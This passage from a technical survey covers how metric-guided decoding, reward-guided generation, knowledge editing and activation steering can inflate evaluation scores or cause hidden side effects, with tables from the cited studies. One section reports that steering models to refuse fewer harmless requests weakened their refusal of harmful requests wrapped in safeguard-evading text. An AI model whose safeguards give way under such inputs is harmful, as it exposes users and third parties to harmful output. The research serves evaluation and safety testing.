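$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

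A second metric with equally large errors, which have a correlation of $\rho$ with the first metric's errors, will register a share of

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2+\rho\,\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

If quality and error have equal variance and the two metrics' errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.6$, then for every point gained on the guiding metric, the second metric rises by 0.8 and true quality by only 0.5. The second metric gives an unbiased estimate of the quality gain only if its errors are uncorrelated with the first's. Neural metrics often have similar designs and training data, so their errors are likely to be correlated.

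Pombal and colleagues found this kind of distortion in individual sentences. They compared greedy translations, chosen without any metric, from the 7-billion-parameter model and its 70-billion-parameter version. Scores from COMET and chrF, a metric based on overlapping characters, moved in the same direction for over 70% of sentences. With MBR by COMET, this fell to about 63%, and sentences with no change in chrF still gained almost 2 points of COMET on average. MBR by BLEURT distorted COMET scores in a similar way, but less strongly.

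The effect on average scores is less consistent. MBR with BLEURT slightly lowered COMET for English to Chinese, but for the other three language directions, choosing translations with either metric raised the average score on the other. Language models used as judges have the same problem. Using the judge model Prometheus 2 to pick Chinese-to-English translations raised its own average score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78.

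A metric can also interfere with evaluation when it is used to select training data rather than outputs. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on data selected with one of three metrics, and each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. The effect was milder than with MBR, though, and most metrics scored the selected data above a random sample.

### What human raters found

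To compare metrics with human judgments, Kovacs and colleagues sampled translations from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro for 14 language pairs and applied MBR or quality estimation with many different metrics. Choosing translations by MetricX, a neural metric, improved the average MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.66 (lower is better). The score on XCOMET-XXL, a neural metric from another family, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5, but sentence-level BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1.

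For six of the language pairs, raters marked errors in translations of 400 passages each. In their judgment, translations chosen by a single metric were not generally better than those from greedy search. In some cases they were significantly worse, as with MetricX for Chinese to English, although the same translations scored significantly better than greedy ones on other neural metrics.

Earlier studies found that people preferred MBR translations. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this preference came from smoother language, and that the loss of accuracy is more noticeable now because newer models write smoothly anyway. Single-metric decoding did increase accuracy errors in most language pairs. A single rater judged all versions of each passage, so the versions are comparable, but no second rater checked the judgments.

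Guidance by a metric can still bring real improvements. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) used one quality estimation metric to choose among up to 1,024 candidate translations and did not use that metric in the evaluation. Four bilingual annotators then rated 50 English-to-Japanese passages for each model size, on a scale where higher is better.

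| Human rating, by size of Qwen2.5 model | One candidate | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

These results conflict with those for Gemini less than they seem to. The single candidate here is a random sample at full temperature, which is often worse than a greedy translation, so there were more bad outputs to avoid by using the metric. The smaller models also had more room to improve.

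The same study shows that scores can mislead even when they come from a different metric than the one used to select the outputs. For English to Icelandic, all the neural metrics rose steadily with the number of candidates, while BLEU and a character-based metric fell for every model except the largest. The chosen translations often mixed in irrelevant languages such as Chinese. The neural metrics used for judging had not selected these translations, but they failed to penalise the same fault as the metric that had.

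### Combining or correcting metrics

One correction is to choose the output using several metrics instead of one. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. Human raters found the chosen outputs significantly better than those from greedy search, and the best version of the method came first in five of the six language pairs. Averaging helps because different metrics make partly different errors, which reduces $\sigma_e^2$ in the formula above. Averaging does not solve the evaluation problem, because every metric in the average has influenced the output.

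Pombal and colleagues instead correct the evaluation score. Their method, MintAdjust, learns to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, using translations that were chosen without any metric. It then predicts COMET scores for the system that used COMET to choose its translations. If that system's actual COMET score is unusually high compared with its scores on the other metrics, the prediction will be lower and probably more realistic.

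They tested the method on a 2024 translation competition. One system there used COMET for MBR and ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human evaluation. The table shows how well each metric's comparisons of that system with its rivals agreed with human comparisons, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Agreement with human comparisons | All rivals | Strong rivals only |
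|---|---|---|
| COMET, which guided the system | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Replacing COMET with another neural metric made agreement slightly worse, and MintAdjust improved it only a little. One of the 18 versions Kovacs and colleagues tried reached 0.866, but all were compared on the same human data, so the best one's advantage may shrink on a new competition. They consider automatic evaluation of such systems an open problem and recommend human ratings where possible.

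### Reward models as guide and judge

For general-purpose language models, the usual guide is a reward model, a network that scores how good a reply is, or a classifier that predicts whether it will be safe. Many methods multiply each token's probability by a factor that grows with the score:

$$P'(w_t \mid w_{<t}) \propto P(w_t \mid w_{<t})\, e^{\lambda V(w_{\le t})}$$

where $V$ is the score of the text so far and $\lambda$ sets the strength. If the researcher reports the average reward of the finished replies, a larger $\lambda$ can raise the result without making the replies better.

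*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) applies ARGS to Qwen3-8B. ARGS adds a weighted reward to the probability of each likely next token. When the weight is higher, the replies can earn more reward but win or tie less often in comparisons judged by GPT-4. This would have looked like an improvement if reward were the only measure. Capping the reward for each token tightly enough prevented the problem.

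Some current work still uses the same model to train the guide and to evaluate the output. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict from a model's hidden states whether the finished reply will be safe. During generation, their method rejects any token that lowers this prediction below a threshold. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct provides the safety labels for training and also judges whether the final replies are harmless.

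On one dataset, the share of harmless replies rises from 0.76 to 0.935, while an older method guided by the same network reaches 0.795. Comparing the two methods is fairer than comparing either with the unguided model, because both use information about the judge's standards. But if Llama consistently misjudges some kind of reply, the network can learn the mistake, and the guided replies will score higher for it. Einbinder and colleagues also report scores from a separate reward model and similarity to the unguided reply, but neither tests harmlessness directly, as human labels for a sample of the replies would.

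*The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more independent test. It guides models that were not trained to follow instructions. The method samples four replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. Then, 12 times, it cuts the current reply at a random point, rewrites the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version according to the change in reward. The main tests are science questions and mathematics problems with known answers, and programming tasks where the code has to work. The average score rises from 0.398 to 0.557 for Qwen2.5-7B, and the four other models also improve.

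The reward model did not define success on these tasks, so its errors cannot inflate the scores directly. But part of the gain comes from answering in the required format. For Llama-3-8B, the share of mathematics replies with a properly marked final answer rose from 3.2% to 28.5%, while accuracy rose only from 1.6% to 4.2%. A larger reward model did not reliably improve scores. On the programming tasks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.622 with a reward model of 0.6 billion parameters and 0.500 with one of 8 billion.

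The same paper reports a much larger rise on AlpacaEval 2.0, from 8.8 to 44.5 for Qwen3-8B-Base. In this benchmark, a language model compares replies to open-ended requests. This is weaker evidence because a judge model and a reward model may both give higher scores for features such as length or tidy formatting, much as related translation metrics share errors.

The main comparison is with ordinary sampling and a search method without a reward model, so it does not separate the effect of the reward model from that of the rewriting procedure. Sampling 16 complete replies and keeping the one with the highest reward would be a closer baseline, since it would use the same reward model and a similar number of attempts.

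## Measuring side effects without a reference answer

When information about the answer leaks into an intervention, it can also affect replies to unrelated questions. Suppose an edit only adds 10 to the logit of "Paris" on every prompt. If "Paris" had a 0.1% probability as the location of the Space Needle, the edit raises it to about 96%. Paraphrases give similar results, so the edit looks both successful and general. But it also raises the probability of "Paris" as Mozart's birthplace from 0.001% to 18%. Tests about the Space Needle cannot detect this, so testers also need to check unrelated questions.

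### A locality score that barely depends on knowledge

Locality is supposed to catch this kind of edit. Yao and colleagues defined it as agreement with the model's output before the edit, but many researchers compare the edited model with a stored answer instead. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* sampled 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, had the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer them, and used GPT-5 nano to judge whether each reply agreed with the stored answer. Only about 33% did. For the rest, the model lacked the knowledge that the edit was supposed to preserve.

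The unedited model's teacher-forced token accuracy was 40.6% in the group where its own reply had agreed with the stored answer and 37.6% in the group where it had not.

Much of this floor comes from the answer tokens that teacher forcing supplies. In one of the paper's examples, the answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". If each word is one token, a model that gets "Massachusetts" wrong can still predict the other three words and score 75%. Having learned the answer helps mainly with the first token, and may not help even there, because a chat model may start with a full sentence while the stored answer starts with a name. Even in the group where the replies agreed, only 0.5% of them matched the stored string exactly.

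An edit could therefore erase a lot of knowledge and hardly lower the score. Scores on the usual locality test for counterfactual edits also have a floor. A model passes this test if it gives the true answer a higher probability than the edit target. On MCF, the unedited model passes 97.6% of the time when its knowledge agrees with the dataset and 81.2% of the time when it does not.

Papers still measure side effects differently. In November 2026, *MuEdit* defined locality as top-1 accuracy on a stored answer, while *ROSE* checked whether the edited model gives the same output as the original.

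### Comparing the model with itself

The locality paper proposes comparing the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit, immediately after the question $q$. If $p$ and $p^*$ are the two distributions, and $S_k$ and $S_k^*$ are their sets of $k$ most probable tokens, the two measures are

$$D_{KL}(q) = \sum_w p(w \mid q)\,\log\frac{p(w \mid q)}{p^*(w \mid q)}, \qquad \text{Overlap}_k(q) = \frac{|S_k \cap S_k^*|}{k}$$

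Neither measure requires a stored answer or answer tokens in the input, so the floor disappears. An unchanged model has a divergence of 0 and an overlap of 100%.

Suppose an edit has changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, and the unrelated prompt is "The native language of Montesquieu is".

| Invented probabilities | French | Latin | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
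| After the edit | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

"French" is still more probable than "English", so the usual counterfactual test counts this as a pass, although "English" has become seven times as likely. The top token is also the same. But the top-two overlap falls to 50%, because "English" has replaced "Latin", and the divergence is

$$0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.15} + 0.15\ln\tfrac{0.15}{0.1} + 0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.35} \approx 0.26$$

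The divergence alone does not show which token became more likely. An edit that made "Latin" more likely could have the same score, but it would damage the model without leaking the edit target. A tester who suspects leakage should therefore also report the target's probability on unrelated questions, as Zhang and colleagues did when they asked about the founder of Amazon after an edit about Microsoft.

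### Varying the protection of other knowledge

To find out which measures respond to real changes in the model, the researchers used a setting built into MEMIT, which chooses a weight change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \|\Delta k_j\|^2$$

The first sum makes the keys $k_i$ of the edited facts retrieve their new values $m_i$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises any effect on the keys $k_j$ of other knowledge, so a smaller $\lambda$ protects that knowledge less. The experiment applied 2,000 edits at once to Llama-3-8B-Instruct at each of five strengths.

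| $\lambda$ | MCF: true answer beats target (%) | MCF: KL | ZsRE: teacher-forced accuracy (%) | ZsRE: KL | ZsRE: same top token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 0 | 38.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 39.4 | 0.046 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 42.2 | 0.448 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 87.7 | 0.431 | 43.4 | 0.659 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 43.1 | 0.761 | 38.4 |
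| 150 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 42.9 | 1.032 | 29.4 |

The divergence rises steadily as the protection weakens, while the scores based on stored answers hardly change. On ZsRE, every edited model scores higher than the unedited one. The likely reason is that 2,000 edits with short answers taught the model to reply in the style of the stored answers, since exact matches also rose, from 0.2% to about 5%. If so, the edits leaked the format of the scored answers, but probably not their content, because the scored questions were unrelated to the edits.

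A change of style also raises the divergence. If the original model begins its answer with "The" and the edited model begins with a name, the top token changes even if the edited model still gives the correct fact. This may be why, at the usual $\lambda$, the top token stays the same on 76.8% of MCF prompts, which are unfinished sentences, but on only 43.6% of ZsRE questions.

The close match between divergence and $\lambda$ is also partly expected, because the penalty directly limits changes to the activations that produce the output. The match shows that the measure is sensitive, but not that users would notice the difference. The older measures sometimes detect the change too. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MCF, the share of prompts where the true answer beats the target fell from 85.5% to 68.5% as $\lambda$ decreased.

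The choice of measure affects which editing method looks best. The researchers compared ten methods, including these five:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ZsRE | Edit success (%) | Teacher-forced locality (%) | KL | Same top token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 92.3 | 43.3 | 0.59 | 46.0 |
| RECT | 91.8 | 43.3 | 0.58 | 46.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.8 | 45.3 | 0.92 | 32.6 |
| AdaEdit | 92.7 | 48.0 | 2.19 | 13.8 |
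| WISE | 40.6 | 39.3 | 1.75 | 53.1 |

A researcher who relied on teacher-forced locality would choose AdaEdit, even though it changes the top token on 86% of the unrelated questions. On MCF, WISE has by far the lowest divergence, 0.09, but its edits succeed only 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the unedited model. Its side effects are small because its edits have little effect overall, so researchers need to report side effects together with edit success.

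These measures look only at the first token after the question, so they miss a reply that starts normally and goes wrong later. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* partly addresses this by also scoring locality on text the model generates itself. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses KL divergence and top-$k$ overlap alongside the usual scores. *KLOD* builds a similar idea into the editing method, assuming that small shifts among the non-target tokens can add up over many edits.

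### Mentioning the edited fact first

Evaluations can also miss side effects because the test questions don't trigger them. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) described "loud facts" in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*. After they used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre made the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome" and made related words such as "Vatican" more likely.

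The CounterFact+ benchmark therefore puts the edited fact in front of each unrelated prompt. For example, one prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows how often GPT-J then assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the edit target.

| True answer beats target (%) | Prompt alone | After the edited fact | Drop |
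|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83 | 63 | 20 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 | 25 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 | 46 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 42 |

The added sentence contains the word "English", so the prompt supplies the target. That is why the unedited model also drops by 20 points. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that it may be repeating a recent word. Because the unedited model is given the same target, it serves as a baseline. If the effects of the added sentence and the edit are additive, the edit accounts for about 26 points of ROME's 46-point drop and 5 of fine-tuning's 25.

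Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, well before the 2026 work on locality. Adding the edited fact increased it about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for fine-tuning. (The printed values are too small for the changes in probability that the same paper reports, probably because the code averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing. The ratios are unaffected.)

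The ranking of methods also reverses. In GPT-2 XL, ROME and MEMIT beat fine-tuning by 5 or 6 points on the original prompts, but when the edited fact is placed before the prompt, fine-tuning scores 38%, MEMIT 32% and ROME 14%. Fine-tuning does worse on paraphrases of the edit, however, so it is not the better editor overall.

### Losing general abilities

An edit can also damage abilities unrelated to the edited fact. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with eight tasks, including arithmetic problems, summarisation, dialogue and sentiment analysis. These tasks have answer keys, but the editing method never used them, so a leaked edit target cannot raise the scores.

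They applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. Performance generally fell as they made more edits, whether one after another or in larger batches. The worst method was KN, which changes individual neurons that seem to store a fact. A single KN edit reduced LLaMA-1's performance to nearly zero on every task.

Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting, meaning that the edits change the weights more than the new facts require. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, one edit changed 20% of the entries in the edited matrix by more than 7.7% of their original size. After 15 edits, 72.8% of the entries had changed by more than that amount. But more edits would change more weights under almost any explanation of the damage, so these figures are weak evidence for overfitting.

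The proposed remedy, RECT, tests more directly whether the whole edit is needed. It keeps the 40% of weight changes that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. Models edited this way kept over 94% of the reliability and generalization of ordinary edited models, and did better than them on most of the general tasks. Much of an ordinary edit therefore seems unnecessary for producing the target.

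Gu and colleagues left open whether RECT would still help with many more edits. The later comparison of ten methods suggests it may not. After 2,000 edits in one batch, RECT and MEMIT had almost the same KL divergence (0.58 and 0.59 on ZsRE, 0.42 and 0.43 on MCF). However, that comparison measured changes on unrelated questions, not performance on the eight tasks.

Large losses are not inevitable with newer methods, as CrispEdit's small loss on the instruction-following test showed.

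### Eleven side effects of steering

Steering needs similar checks, because a vector that inserts the target into every reply may make those replies worse in other ways. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) has the broadest set of checks so far. It tests 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines, on two Gemma 2 models.

| Group | What the suite measures |
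|---|---|
| Target | How clearly the reply expresses the concept |
| Language and tasks | Fluency, relevance to the request, language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics, following precise instructions |
| Safety and reliability | Unsafe replies, needless refusals, two measures of social bias, truthfulness |
| Properties of the method | Transfer to other languages, amount of training data needed, dependence on which examples it contains |

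The second and third groups contain 11 measures. To combine them, the researchers compare each steered score with the unsteered model's score and divide by the range of the scale:

$$D(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j(\alpha)$ is the score on measure $j$ at steering strength $\alpha$, and $s_j$ is that measure's range. The sign is reversed for measures where a lower score is better. A result of 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of the range.

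Stronger steering generally increased both expression of the target and harm. At its chosen strength, A-PSR raised the concept score on the larger model by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12. For the same gain, methods that learned their intervention by gradient descent usually did less harm than methods that computed a direction from average activations.

No activation steering method expressed the target more strongly than prompting without causing more unwanted change. This result doesn't depend much on how the 11 measures are weighted. Yang, Jiang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8% of them no method beat prompting on both counts. When they drew weights that concentrated on just a few measures, this held for 89% of the sets with the smaller model and 92% with the larger one. However, prompting was tested at only one strength, so A-PSR's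 higher concept scores may still be worth the extra unwanted change to someone who needs them.

An average can also hide serious harm. If one measure collapsed completely while the other ten stayed the same, the average would be 0.09, lower than A-PSR's 0.12. Gains on one measure also cancel losses on another. Some weak steering raised scores on general knowledge. Reversing the vector eliminated these gains or turned them into losses, so the gains depended on the vector's direction.

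The tests in other languages, described earlier, also show why a high target score is not enough. The table gives the change in each score from the unsteered smaller model, with scores on scales from 0 to 2.

| | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
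| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

HyperSteer and difference in means express the target just as strongly in the other languages, but their losses in relevance and fluency roughly double or more. Someone who measured only the target would conclude that both methods transfer perfectly. By contrast, FLAS's effect on the target itself falls by more than half.

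The suite also includes vectors from randomly reassigned labels, which barely changed the model at their chosen strength. Unlike Luo and colleagues, the researchers did not match the vectors by KL divergence, so this result does not show how much harm an equally strong disturbance would do.

### Ordinary, related and shifted conditions

General tests can miss harm to behaviour that is closely related to the target. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) therefore divide specificity into three parts. General specificity means preserving fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity means preserving a related behaviour, and robust specificity means preserving that related behaviour when the inputs change. Of the 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks they reviewed, most covered only general specificity, and none covered robust specificity.

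The main experiment applied five steering methods to four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The target was to stop the models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behaviour was refusing harmful requests.

Steering usually worked, raising the share of harmless requests answered by up to 32 percentage points on the dataset used to build the vectors and by up to 57 points on a second dataset. It mostly preserved general knowledge, mathematics, fluency and refusal of openly harmful requests. But when the harmful requests came with text designed to get around the model's safeguards, safety scores fell for every method in every model, even though the researchers had included examples of correct refusal when they built the vectors.

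The good results on openly harmful requests partly result from tuning. Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength that best separated harmless from harmful requests on a validation set, so they selected for correct refusal of openly harmful requests, but not under changed conditions. Tuning on those conditions too might help, but they warn that the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

Goyal and Daumé's second experiment comes closer to answer leakage. Models sometimes ignore a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. Goyal and Daumé steered models to follow the passage and scored them on whether they gave its answer. Because this reference answer is already in the prompt, a vector that only made the model copy nearby text could score well.

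Two further tests checked for this. Without a passage, the steered models answered from memory about as accurately as before, but with an irrelevant or misleading passage, they were more likely to answer wrongly. The vectors seem to have made the models rely more on whatever text was present, without making them better at judging its relevance.

### Why low side effects are not enough

An intervention can have no side effects at all and still owe its success entirely to a stored answer. Suppose an edited model $f^*$ behaves exactly like the original model $f$ except on the edit prompt $x_e$, where it returns the target $y^*$:

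$$f^*(x) = \begin{cases} y^* & \text{if } x = x_e \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An edit that is only a lookup table with one entry still scores 100% on both reliability and locality. Its KL divergence from the unedited model is 0 on every other question, and general abilities are intact. Putting the edited fact in front of another prompt affects the edited model no more than the unedited one. If someone added the test paraphrases to the table, its generalization score would be perfect too.

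GRACE's lookup table is close to this design, and GRACE's score fell sharply when Yang, Sun and colleagues added a short instruction to the question. Locality tests could not have revealed this weakness, because they include no questions about the edited fact.

Large side effects don't prove leakage either. KN's near-total collapse on general tasks shows that the edit broke the model, whatever happened to the target. Some changes are even desirable. If an edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, its answer about Seattle's best-known landmarks should change too, but a KL measure that included this question would count that change as damage.

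Side-effect measures therefore cannot replace questions about the edited fact that have a different correct answer, such as negated questions or questions about consequences. The lookup-table model would still answer "the United States" when asked which country the Space Needle is in.
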